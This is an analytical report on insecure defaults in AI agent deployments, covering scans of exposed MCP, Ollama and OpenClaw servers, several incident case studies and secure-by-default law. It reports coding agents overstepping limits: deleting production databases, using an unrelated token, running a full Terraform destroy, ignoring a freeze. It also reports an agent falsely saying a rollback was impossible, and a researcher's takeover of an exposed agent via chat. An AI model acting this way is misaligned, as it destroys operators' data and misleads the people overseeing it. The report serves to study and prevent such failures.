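The storage company could look up every customer's settings, but nobody has records like that for agents in general. Anthropic has published some figures for Claude Code. Researchers study other agents by reading configuration files that people have put online, searching the source code of tools, or sending messages across the internet to see which systems respond.

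These methods establish different facts. Suppose a researcher finds the settings that Scout's operator saved in a public repository, including a line that makes Scout listen on all interfaces. Perhaps nobody ever ran Scout with that file. If the researcher instead finds a machine that accepts connections on Scout's port, strangers can reach Scout, but it may still require a token. If Scout accepts commands without one, authentication is missing, though perhaps no attacker has noticed. Scout has been compromised only if a stranger has used its payment card or read its email. None of these facts shows whether the operator chose the setting, copied it or never saw it.

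### Settings in public repositories

Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 agent setups on GitHub in September 2026. They counted a repository as a setup if it had at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and a list of MCP servers. In 409 setups (15.4%) they found at least one of three problems:

- 260 setups (9.8%) started an MCP server package without naming a version.
- 101 (3.8%) had a skill that approved a broad range of tools in advance.
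- 67 (2.5%) had a settings file with blanket permission to run code, for example any Python program.

Most of the 15.4% therefore comes from missing version numbers. The two kinds of broad permission together affect 165 setups, or 6.2%. Only 1,063 of the setups configured any MCP servers, and 24.5% of those left out a version.

Some of these problems are milder than they sound. In Claude Code, a skill's advance approval lasts only until the user's next message. Leaving out a version number doesn't always bring in new code, because the package manager may reuse a copy it already has.

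One of the researchers checked the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of them. Agreement fell to 70.7% for cases that had needed a model's judgement, but these hardly affect the total. The overall rate, which includes some formatting problems, is 17.8% if the researchers reject every disputed case and 18.3% if they accept them all.

The choice of repositories is a bigger problem. Kapner and colleagues found them through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which over-represent people who advertise their agent tools. Each repository counts once, however many people use it. Private company settings could be safer or less safe, and the researchers rightly give no margin of error for agents in general. They also left out some files that were only templates, which makes sense for a count of working setups, but other people may copy those templates.

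### Source code of MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official public registry of MCP servers, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. The most common was "unauthenticated network exposure", which the scanner reported in 1,373 servers, or 9.57% of those scanned.

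A scanner like this raises false alarms, so Kraishan estimated its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and adjusted the result:

1. Kraishan checked 42 of the exposure warnings by hand, each from a different server. Thirty were correct, so the precision was 30 ÷ 42, or about 0.71.
2. Multiplying the observed rate by the precision gives 9.57% × 0.71, or about 6.8%.
3. That is roughly 980 of the 14,353 servers.

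The 95% confidence interval, based on only 42 checked warnings, is 5.4% to 7.9%, and it doesn't account for mistakes by the one person who checked them. The correction may also lower the estimate slightly too much, because it assumes each flagged server had a single warning. Flagged servers averaged about two across all categories, so a server with one false warning may have another that is correct.

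The same correction changes some of the other results much more:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Warnings confirmed by hand | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Command injection (input that can run as a command) | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Passing a user's login token to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |

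In raw scanner results, command injection looks more common than passing on a user's token, but after the correction it is only a third as common. Surveys that publish raw results could easily rank problems in the wrong order.

"Unauthenticated network exposure" is also broader than its name suggests. The scanner mostly found code that listens on all interfaces, turns authentication off, or lets any website call the server through a visitor's browser. But a server that listens on all interfaces can still require a password. Kraishan didn't contact any running servers, so 6.8% is the estimated share whose code contains such a setting. The share that a stranger could use may be quite different.

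Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 51.1% of them, the description, packages or network address had changed. In 40.6%, the change was "silent": the description or destination changed while the names and identifiers stayed the same.

Most of this silent drift is probably harmless. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about 90% of the servers with silent drift had one. Some of those edits may only have fixed typos. More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish them from takeovers, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

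Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan infers that a typical user's review of such a server would be out of date on the day of installation. That follows only if people install servers on the day they first appear. Developers often correct a new listing within hours, and someone who installs it a month later gets the corrected version. But the census also missed changes to what the tools do, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

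### MCP servers that answer without a password

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested running servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, and sent each one the message that opens an MCP session. Of these, 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one mistake.

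Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. This is about six times Kraishan's corrected rate, but the two studies covered very different populations. Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers reachable over the internet, whereas many servers in the registry run on the user's own machine. A live test also detects servers with no authentication code, which a search for suspicious lines could easily miss.

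A server that searches public documentation may not need a password. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so this case can't show how common such exposures are. They also don't report that an attacker had taken the data.

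Some of the servers may be open because the first MCP specification, from November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account, the required framework for logins over the web. A developer who followed an early example could easily have built a server without a login, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the open servers were older.

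Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. The researchers fully tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could only test servers that let new programs register automatically and were accessible without a company account.

### Exposed model servers

Hammouchi and Lenzini support their argument about exposed AI systems with *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a study of 320,102 public language-model services. For that study, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA's index for 15 programs on 20 April 2025. Some of these programs don't necessarily involve a language model. One is Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, which accounts for 24,531 of the entries.

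Because a service can appear in the index and still require a password, Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to a sample of services for 13 of the programs. About 80% of the Ollama services responded, compared with 0.5% for Open WebUI and 1.3% for Jan, which are both chat interfaces. Scaling up the samples gives about 133,000 open services, 94% of them Ollama, so the study's evidence of missing passwords is mostly about one of its 15 programs.

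Even the Ollama figure is uncertain. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 entries in their FOFA search. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied storage settings, scanned the internet for Ollama every day for a year. Their highest daily count was 16,821 addresses where Ollama answered, on 25 April 2025, five days after the FOFA search.

Dead entries in FOFA's index are unlikely to explain the ninefold gap, because 80% of the sampled services responded. The index may list some machines many times. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 entries under a single domain that led to only two addresses, though they link that kind of repetition to programs other than Ollama. The daily scan counted each address once, and only on Ollama's usual port. These differences don't clearly explain the gap either. The daily scan is probably the better guide to how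 many Ollama servers were open on a given day, because every address it counted had just answered.

The scan also shows how much a total depends on the period it covers. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 live addresses on the last day, 13 February 2026, but 152,137 over the whole year. About a quarter of the addresses seen over the year appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. Cloud machines often change address, so a single installation can add several addresses to the yearly total.

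People also seem to rarely update these servers once they are running. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running Ollama versions that predated the fixes for five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study.

The year-long scan covered Ollama, which isn't an agent, and there appears to be no comparable scan of an agent product. A stranger who finds an open copy of Ollama can use its computing power for free and perhaps delete its models, but doesn't get into somebody's email account, as they might with an agent.

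### Exposed OpenClaw installations

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from hundreds to more than 600,000. Two come from companies that sell security data, Censys (*OpenClaw in the Wild*) and SecurityScorecard (*Beyond the Hype*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports an early version of SecurityScorecard's results, and the security vendor Penligent collects later ones from the press. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites figures from March. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* is a public list that also promotes a product for securing agents. The earliest case is in a report by MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation.

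| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | MITRE | Hundreds | Control interfaces found by one researcher |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages with one of OpenClaw's two earlier names in the title |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard's scan |
| February, updated | SecurityScorecard | About 42,900 | Addresses with a control panel |
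| After that | Penligent | 135,000, then 220,000 | Press reports of SecurityScorecard's totals |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | More than 500,000 | Installations facing the internet |
| Undated | fanweixiao | 605,904 | Entries on the public list |

Censys searched page titles for exposed OpenClaw installations and saw the number grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214, nearly double. Some of that increase is real, because OpenClaw was spreading very quickly, but much of it may come from a change in search method. SecurityScorecard also began by searching page titles, which found 24,034 installations. It reached the higher count by the end of the day by searching for OpenClaw's icon instead, and only 23,505 of those installations showed an active control panel.

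Installations and addresses aren't interchangeable either. The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses, an average of 1.4 installations per address. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the smaller number on 9 February, and readers who saw both could easily have mistaken them for competing estimates. The figures in SecurityScorecard's own report also don't match. Its summary gives 42,900 addresses, but its account of the icon search gives 4,574 after removing duplicates. In its breakdown of those 4,574 by hosting company, the counts for the ten companies listed add up to 7,122.

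The later totals come from a dashboard that SecurityScorecard updates every 15 minutes. A February news article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, put the count at more than three times the early figure. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to the number of new users. But neither of the company's reports explains whether the dashboard removes installations that have gone offline. If it doesn't, the totals could be much higher than the number still online. For Ollama, the total for the year was more than nine times the number live on the last day. A security practitioner's notes, Defenders Initiative's *OpenClaw fka ClawdBot Moltbot*, also question the dashboard's accuracy and SecurityScorecard's description of the data.

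None of these large counts measures missing passwords. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed about 15,200 as vulnerable to remote takeover because of known software flaws, which an installation with a strong password can also have. Attackers can exploit one of these flaws by getting the user to click a malicious link, even if OpenClaw listens only on loopback.

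*ASTELD* reports 500,000 installations, including "15,000+" that attackers could exploit directly. SecurityScorecard gave almost the same number of exploitable installations in February, when it counted fewer than a tenth as many installations in total. The number may have barely changed because operators updated their software, or because *ASTELD* combined an old count of vulnerable installations with a new total.

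Reports of actual break-ins need particular care. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that attackers were already gaining access and cited 549 installations that SecurityScorecard had linked to "prior breach activity". SecurityScorecard explains that this link means the organisation hosting the installation had appeared in earlier breach records, so the breach could have happened before OpenClaw existed. The company's updated report gives 53,300 such installations, more than the total it had found.

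MITRE's case is much smaller but is stronger evidence of danger. The researcher who found hundreds of control interfaces read credentials from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also got the agent to use its skills by typing requests into the chat, which led to full control of the container it ran in. The case demonstrates a takeover by a researcher, not a criminal, and it doesn't show how many of the other interfaces were equally open.

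Security companies have a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, and the sources with the highest figures give little detail about how they got them. But Censys, which also sells security data, reported a lower number and pointed out that most installations required a token. It makes more sense to judge each count by its method than by who published it.

### How many of these values were defaults?

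An internet scan can at best count exposed installations, which doesn't show how many operators kept an unsafe default. A high count could mean that operators rarely change the default, or just that the product is popular. There also appears to be no public count of OpenClaw installations behind firewalls, so even a perfect scan wouldn't give the percentage of installations that are exposed.

SecurityScorecard attributes the 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations to an unsafe default, reporting that OpenClaw listens on all interfaces "out of the box." Censys, writing within days of the same events, reports that OpenClaw listens only locally by default. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* supports Censys's account, except for containers. That page covers a later version, but it suggests that SecurityScorecard's explanation applies at most to containers. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration,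 cloud deployment and deliberate choice as causes of exposure, but doesn't estimate how common each one is.

Hou and colleagues similarly claim that Ollama is public by default and has no authentication. They are right about the authentication, because Ollama's interface has no built-in login. But Ollama listens only on the loopback address by default, so an exposed copy usually means that someone changed that address, published a container's port or put a proxy in front of it.

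The study contains one rare clue about how servers became reachable, which comes from ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows. Of the ComfyUI installations with a publicly visible status page, 41% were running with the option `--listen 0.0.0.0`. A person or a script had added that option, so it wasn't an untouched default, though it may have come from a copied command.

The missing version numbers that Kapner and colleagues found are the clearest examples of defaults in any of these studies, because the package manager picks the version when the file doesn't specify one. The broad permissions in the same study are different, because somebody had to write them or click "don't ask again".

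Kraishan concludes more broadly from the census that defaults, not attackers, account for most of the weaknesses. The part about attackers has good support. The scan found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.027%, or about four servers, compared with roughly 980 that have an exposed setting. The scanner could miss disguised instructions, and attackers might have taken over some of the 370 servers that moved to a new host, but they would have to be hiding in a great many servers to match the number with an exposed setting.

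It is less certain that these settings come from defaults. Kraishan describes the exposed settings as the easiest path in current templates and frameworks, but didn't compare the flagged code with those templates. True defaults are also hard to detect with a text search. The search can find `host="0.0.0.0"` because a developer wrote it, but if the developer leaves the address blank and the framework listens on all interfaces, there may be nothing to find. Code that turns authentication off is also an explicit setting.

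Whether these settings count as defaults depends partly on point of view. If a developer types 0.0.0.0, that value is a default for an operator who installs the server and changes nothing. Kraishan's conclusion is therefore reasonable for operators, but the census doesn't show how the developers arrived at their settings.

Kraishan recommends that frameworks listen on loopback unless a developer configures another address. This default would protect only servers whose code leaves the address blank, and the census probably undercounted those. A researcher could find out how many developers inherited 0.0.0.0 from a template by comparing their code with popular templates and checking whether each project's first version already contained the value.

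## What do incident reports show about defaults as a cause of harm?

Incident reports, unlike internet scans, can show how a single failure unfolded from start to finish, and sometimes which setting turned a mistake into a loss. In the three best-documented cases, a coding agent deleted a live database. All three owners recovered their data, although many headlines suggest otherwise.

### PocketOS

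PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives this order of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. Crane created a Railway token for adding and removing web domains, and PocketOS stored it in a file.
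2. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
3. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It went looking for a token and found the one for domains, in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume held the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with every recent backup that PocketOS could see.

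The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Published sources date the deletion to either 24 or 25 April. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, a day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which puts it on 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reproduces a post by Crane dated 25 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

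When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway, and his customers were already working from the old backup. The security vendor Curity and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both misreport those 30 hours as the length of the outage.

The OECD summary, which is labeled "AI generated", also reports "significant data loss". That was true over the weekend, but Railway later recovered the database. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

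Crane and Railway disagree about whether every Railway token has full access. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers several levels of access, from a whole account down to one project, and that this token had the widest. But he concedes that "the path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work needed. Account-wide access was therefore a default in practice, even if Crane technically selected it.

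A narrower token might not have prevented the database's deletion. Most of Railway's token levels limit where a token works, but Crane needed one that limited what the token could do. A token restricted to the production project could have managed that project's domains, but presumably it could also have deleted the project's database.

Railway's API deleted volumes immediately by default, while its dashboard kept them for 48 hours so that people could change their minds. Railway's chief executive told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's documentation described it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours apply only to the dashboard.

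Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That might also have worked, but a simple "Are you sure?" prompt wouldn't have, because an agent that can send one request can send a second to confirm it.

Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands. He quotes a Cursor employee who in December 2025 acknowledged "a critical bug" in the product's read-only planning mode, after an agent had deleted another user's files. But Crane doesn't say which approval mode his own agent was using, so Cursor's guardrails may have failed or somebody may have turned them off.

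### Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with it and posted his progress on X. He told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Curity also reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to change code.

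When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Accounts that describe the data as permanently lost repeat the agent's false claim.

Replit was both the tool maker and the hosting provider, so its reply covered both roles. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. Masad also said the company was working on a planning mode in which the agent could discuss a project without changing it.

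These fixes show what the earlier defaults were. Lemkin's experiments and live records shared a database by default, although he hadn't asked for this. He tried to stop the agent from making changes, but he could only type an instruction, and the model didn't follow it.

### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises more caution because parts of the story come from the chatbot itself.

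The caution is justified because a model generates an explanation like any other reply, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained the commands the agent had run and a question from someone who had just lost a database, so an apology would fit well whatever led the model to choose deletion. Crane could check parts of the confession against a session log, such as the statement that the agent never read Railway's documentation, but not the statement "I guessed."

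Another problem with the confession is that the agent admitted breaking a rule that didn't strictly cover what it did. The one safety rule it quoted in full forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command.

An agent's statements about an incident can be false. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation that gives an engineer nothing to fix. An independent activity record, like the one in the MJ Rathbun case, is much better evidence of what an agent did, though it doesn't show why.

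### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and his state file was still on the old one.

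Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* places the deletion at about 11 p.m. on Thursday 26 February:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. Claude Code ran Terraform on the new computer. Without a state file, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and began to create everything again.
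3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run. He told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those.
4. While Claude was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
5. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
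6. Claude had trouble deleting the duplicates individually and announced, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." That command deletes everything in the state file.

Grigorev let it run because it seemed right that Terraform should remove any duplicates it had created. But the file now described the real system, so the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. The platform had stored two and a half years of homework and projects.

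Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains how the trouble started, but Grigorev had caught the mistake before the deletion. The old state file was missing at ten o'clock and turned up at eleven. If it had stayed on the old computer, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the loss to improper supervision, and Grigorev agrees that it was his fault. Critics in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) pointed out that Terraform shows its plan so that somebody can read it before anything changes. The deletion skipped that review because, by Grigorev's account, it ran with automatic approval, which turns off Terraform's normal request for a typed "yes". He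 doesn't say whether he or Claude added the option.

AWS support at first said that the database and all its backups were gone, then found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account. It restored the copy about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick response, Grigorev had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, which stops AWS from deleting a database until someone turns the setting off. By default, Terraform's module for AWS databases leaves this protection off and deletes automatic backups along with the database. Both settings were therefore probably defaults, though he may have chosen them.

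### Which setting would have stopped each loss?

The table lists what contributed to each deletion. The last column covers one change at a time, with everything else kept the same.

| Case | What contributed | Where it came from | Would changing it alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token with access to the whole account | Default in practice | Yes, if limited to domains |
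| PocketOS | Token in a file the agent could read | Operator's choice | Probably |
| PocketOS | Immediate deletion through the API | Default | Yes, with a 48-hour delay |
| PocketOS | Backups deleted with the data | Default | No, but recovery would have been faster |
| PocketOS | Deleting a volume to fix a credential | Model error | Not a setting |
| Replit | One database for development and live use | Default | Yes |
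| Replit | No planning-only mode | Default | Probably, if Lemkin had used it |
| Replit | Changes during a freeze | Model error | Not a setting |
| DataTalks.Club | Two projects in one Terraform setup | Operator's choice, against Claude's advice | Probably |
| DataTalks.Club | State file left on the old computer | Operator's mistake | Probably |
| DataTalks.Club | Terraform treats a missing state file as an empty one | Default | Probably |
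| DataTalks.Club | Terraform's request for a "yes" turned off | Operator's or agent's choice | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection off | Probably a default | Yes, unless the agent turned it on and off itself |
| DataTalks.Club | Backups deleted with the database | Probably a default | No, but recovery would have been faster |
| DataTalks.Club | Swapping the state file, then deleting everything in it | Model error | Not a setting |

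In every case, a model made an error, and a stricter setting for at least one default would have prevented the loss. The defaults didn't cause the deletions on their own, since the deletions wouldn't have happened if the models had behaved well. But developers can't switch off model errors, and someone could have changed each of these defaults in advance.

The best candidates for a single default that would have prevented each incident are a delay on API deletion for PocketOS, a separate development database for Replit, and deletion protection for DataTalks.Club. All three are settings of the service that stores the data. A stricter approval mode in the harness would have been less reliable. Grigorev knew that Claude was about to run `terraform destroy` and thought it was a good idea, so he would probably have approved the command if prompted.

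Of these candidates, only deletion protection strictly fails closed, by refusing the request. A separate database keeps the agent away from live records, and Railway accepts the request but delays the deletion so that it can be reversed. With an agent, the delay has an advantage over a refusal because the request appears to succeed, so nothing prompts the agent to try another method, and the owner has two days to notice. A refusal can prompt the agent to look for a way around it, and Grigorev acknowledges that anyone with enough access can turn deletion protection off with a command.

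### A missing configuration file

Udinmwen's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (November 2026) describes a coding assistant doing a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Operators often keep credentials in these variables to avoid writing them into files.

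An ordinary program would probably have stopped. Suppose a review script begins with this line:

```python
settings = open("review-settings.txt").read()
```

If the file doesn't exist, Python reports an error and the script ends. Somebody then has to find the file or write a new one. When an agent tries to open the same file, the harness passes the error message to the model, which chooses what to do next. Because it still has a review to finish, the model might run `env`, which prints every environment variable, in case the missing settings are there. The output includes the passwords, which then become part of the conversation.

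In two of the deletions, the agent responded to an obstacle by doing something more drastic. At PocketOS the obstacle was a credential that didn't match, and at DataTalks.Club it was a set of duplicates that Claude couldn't delete one at a time. A check that fails closed will stop a program, but an agent may just look for another way in. The check protects the operator if every other route is also closed, or if the harness ends the task when the check fails. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly argues that limits on what an agent can access matter more than attempts to block every dangerous command.

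The evidence for the leak itself is thin, and there appears to be no public log or technical report to check. TechRadar, which published the article, tagged it with the names of the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout. A month earlier, Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered the launch of AI Scout, which shows companies the AI tools, prompts and agents that their staff use. NordLayer is therefore the likely source of the story, and it sells AI Scout to people who worry about this kind of leak.

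It is also unclear whether the "leak" exposed the passwords to strangers or only put them in the model's conversation and the logs of the company that runs it. The second would still be a reason to replace them, but it would be a much smaller incident. According to TechRadar's headline, the assistant "admits" to the leak over ten sessions, which is another case of a model's output being reported as a confession. The behaviour is plausible because any agent with a shell can run `env`. The report helps show how such a leak can happen, but it isn't good evidence of how often leaks happen or how much damage this one did.

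### A changed default in Claude Code

Operators can rarely prove that a changed default caused a problem, because only the vendor knows when the default changed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code had become worse and traced them to three changes in its own software.

The first was a change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic now says the change was wrong. Anyone who had never chosen an effort level got less reasoning on every task, even though their settings file had not changed.

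Another of the three problems was a bug. Willison (2026) singles out a change made on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

Users had mostly suspected the model, which hadn't changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes affected different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. If Anthropic, with its own release history, needed weeks to separate three causes, an operator with one installation would have had little chance of doing so.

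This is a company's account of its own mistake, like xAI's explanation of the instructions that returned to Grok's prompt. It is more convincing than most such accounts because Anthropic names the setting, both values and the date, and had no obvious reason to invent an error. The harm was poorer work rather than lost data. The change also can't explain either of the deletions that involved Claude. DataTalks.Club lost its database on 26 February, before the default changed, and PocketOS lost its own on 24 April, after the fixes and in a different harness.

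### Which incidents become public

People publish dramatic incidents that they noticed. A deleted database takes a website down within minutes, but a leaked password can go unnoticed, so published cases probably overrepresent deletions relative to leaks.

These authors aren't typical operators either. Lemkin had a large following among software founders, and Rootly puts Grigorev's community at more than 100,000 learners. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. Each had a good reason to write in public, and Crane also had a dispute with Railway and had contacted lawyers. Grigorev's account of who was to blame deserves somewhat more trust, because he mostly blames himself.

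Publicity may even affect whether lost data is recovered. Railway says it keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all its customers, and it recovered PocketOS's database after the post had spread. But a Railway employee told the customer who lost a volume on 13 April that the deletion was permanent.

Many similar cases probably go no further than a support forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway user johanstivenrengifo writes that they asked the integrated AI agent to look into a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of production backups, then set up an empty replacement. If this was Railway's own agent, the account conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that the agent holds every destructive change for the user to review, unless Railway added that protection later. Nobody replied to the post, and the user marked it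 as solved.

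## What does secure-by-default doctrine require, and has it worked?

One stricter default at the hosting provider would have prevented the loss of each of the three deleted databases. Security agencies have asked software makers for stricter defaults for years, mostly through voluntary guidance. The UK and the European Union have now turned part of that guidance into law.

### Loosening guides instead of hardening guides

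The fullest statement of the doctrine is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its co-authors, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in other countries, published in April 2023 and expanded that October. *Shifting the Balance* defines a product as secure by default if it resists the most common attacks "out of the box", at no extra charge and without any work by the user. The product should also make customers aware that departing from the safe settings increases their risk.

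The agencies apply this to AI software as well as ordinary programs. Several of their recommendations bear directly on agents:

- A product shouldn't ship with a password that every copy shares. The administrator should have to set one during installation, or each device should come with its own.
- Customers should get good audit logs without paying extra or configuring anything.
- Developers should remove insecure old features even if this breaks something for existing customers.
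- Each new setting is a burden on users, so developers should ask whether it needs to exist. The agencies would ideally build in the safest behaviour and offer no setting at all, which is nearly the opposite of "how about making it configurable?"

Many vendors publish a hardening guide, a list of changes that make a product safer after installation. CISA and its partners object that many customers never learn the guide exists and that attackers can read it as a list of weak points. They propose that vendors instead ship the product in its safest state with a "loosening guide" that lists the protections a customer might remove and the risk of removing each.

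OpenClaw's hardened configuration is a hardening guide in this sense. A loosening guide for Scout, the invented market-research agent, might include this entry: "Scout needs to listen on all interfaces only if other machines send it commands. Anyone who can reach Scout's machine can then try to log in, so set your own token first."

A loosening guide has the advantage that people find it when they need it. An operator whose second machine can't connect to Scout will look for the cause, whereas nobody has a reason to search for a hardening guide when their agent already works. But operators may copy the setting and skip the explanation. Ollama's example of 0.0.0.0 spread through other people's instructions in much this way, and ready-made snippets from a loosening guide could too.

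Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the guidelines as voluntary, though observers saw them as a step towards making software companies liable for security flaws. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that smaller manufacturers may struggle with many of the recommendations, and small teams write a lot of agent software.

### The UK's ban on universal passwords

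Since 29 April 2024, UK regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned universal default passwords in consumer products that connect to the internet or to other devices. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and manufacturers can't just number passwords in sequence. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

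This law covers physical products and the software they need to work. A smart speaker with a built-in agent would be covered. An agent downloaded to a laptop or a rented server generally wouldn't be, because the download isn't a connectable product in its own right and the law exempts most ordinary computers. Langflow's old default password, "langflow", is the kind of value the UK wanted to get rid of, but the ban doesn't cover products like Langflow. The password rule also doesn't cover approval modes, spending limits or goals.

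### The EU's secure-default requirement

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply in the EU. Its first annex, reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires products to come with "a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. That could help with leftover settings, since an operator who can't find every old permission could at least clear them all.

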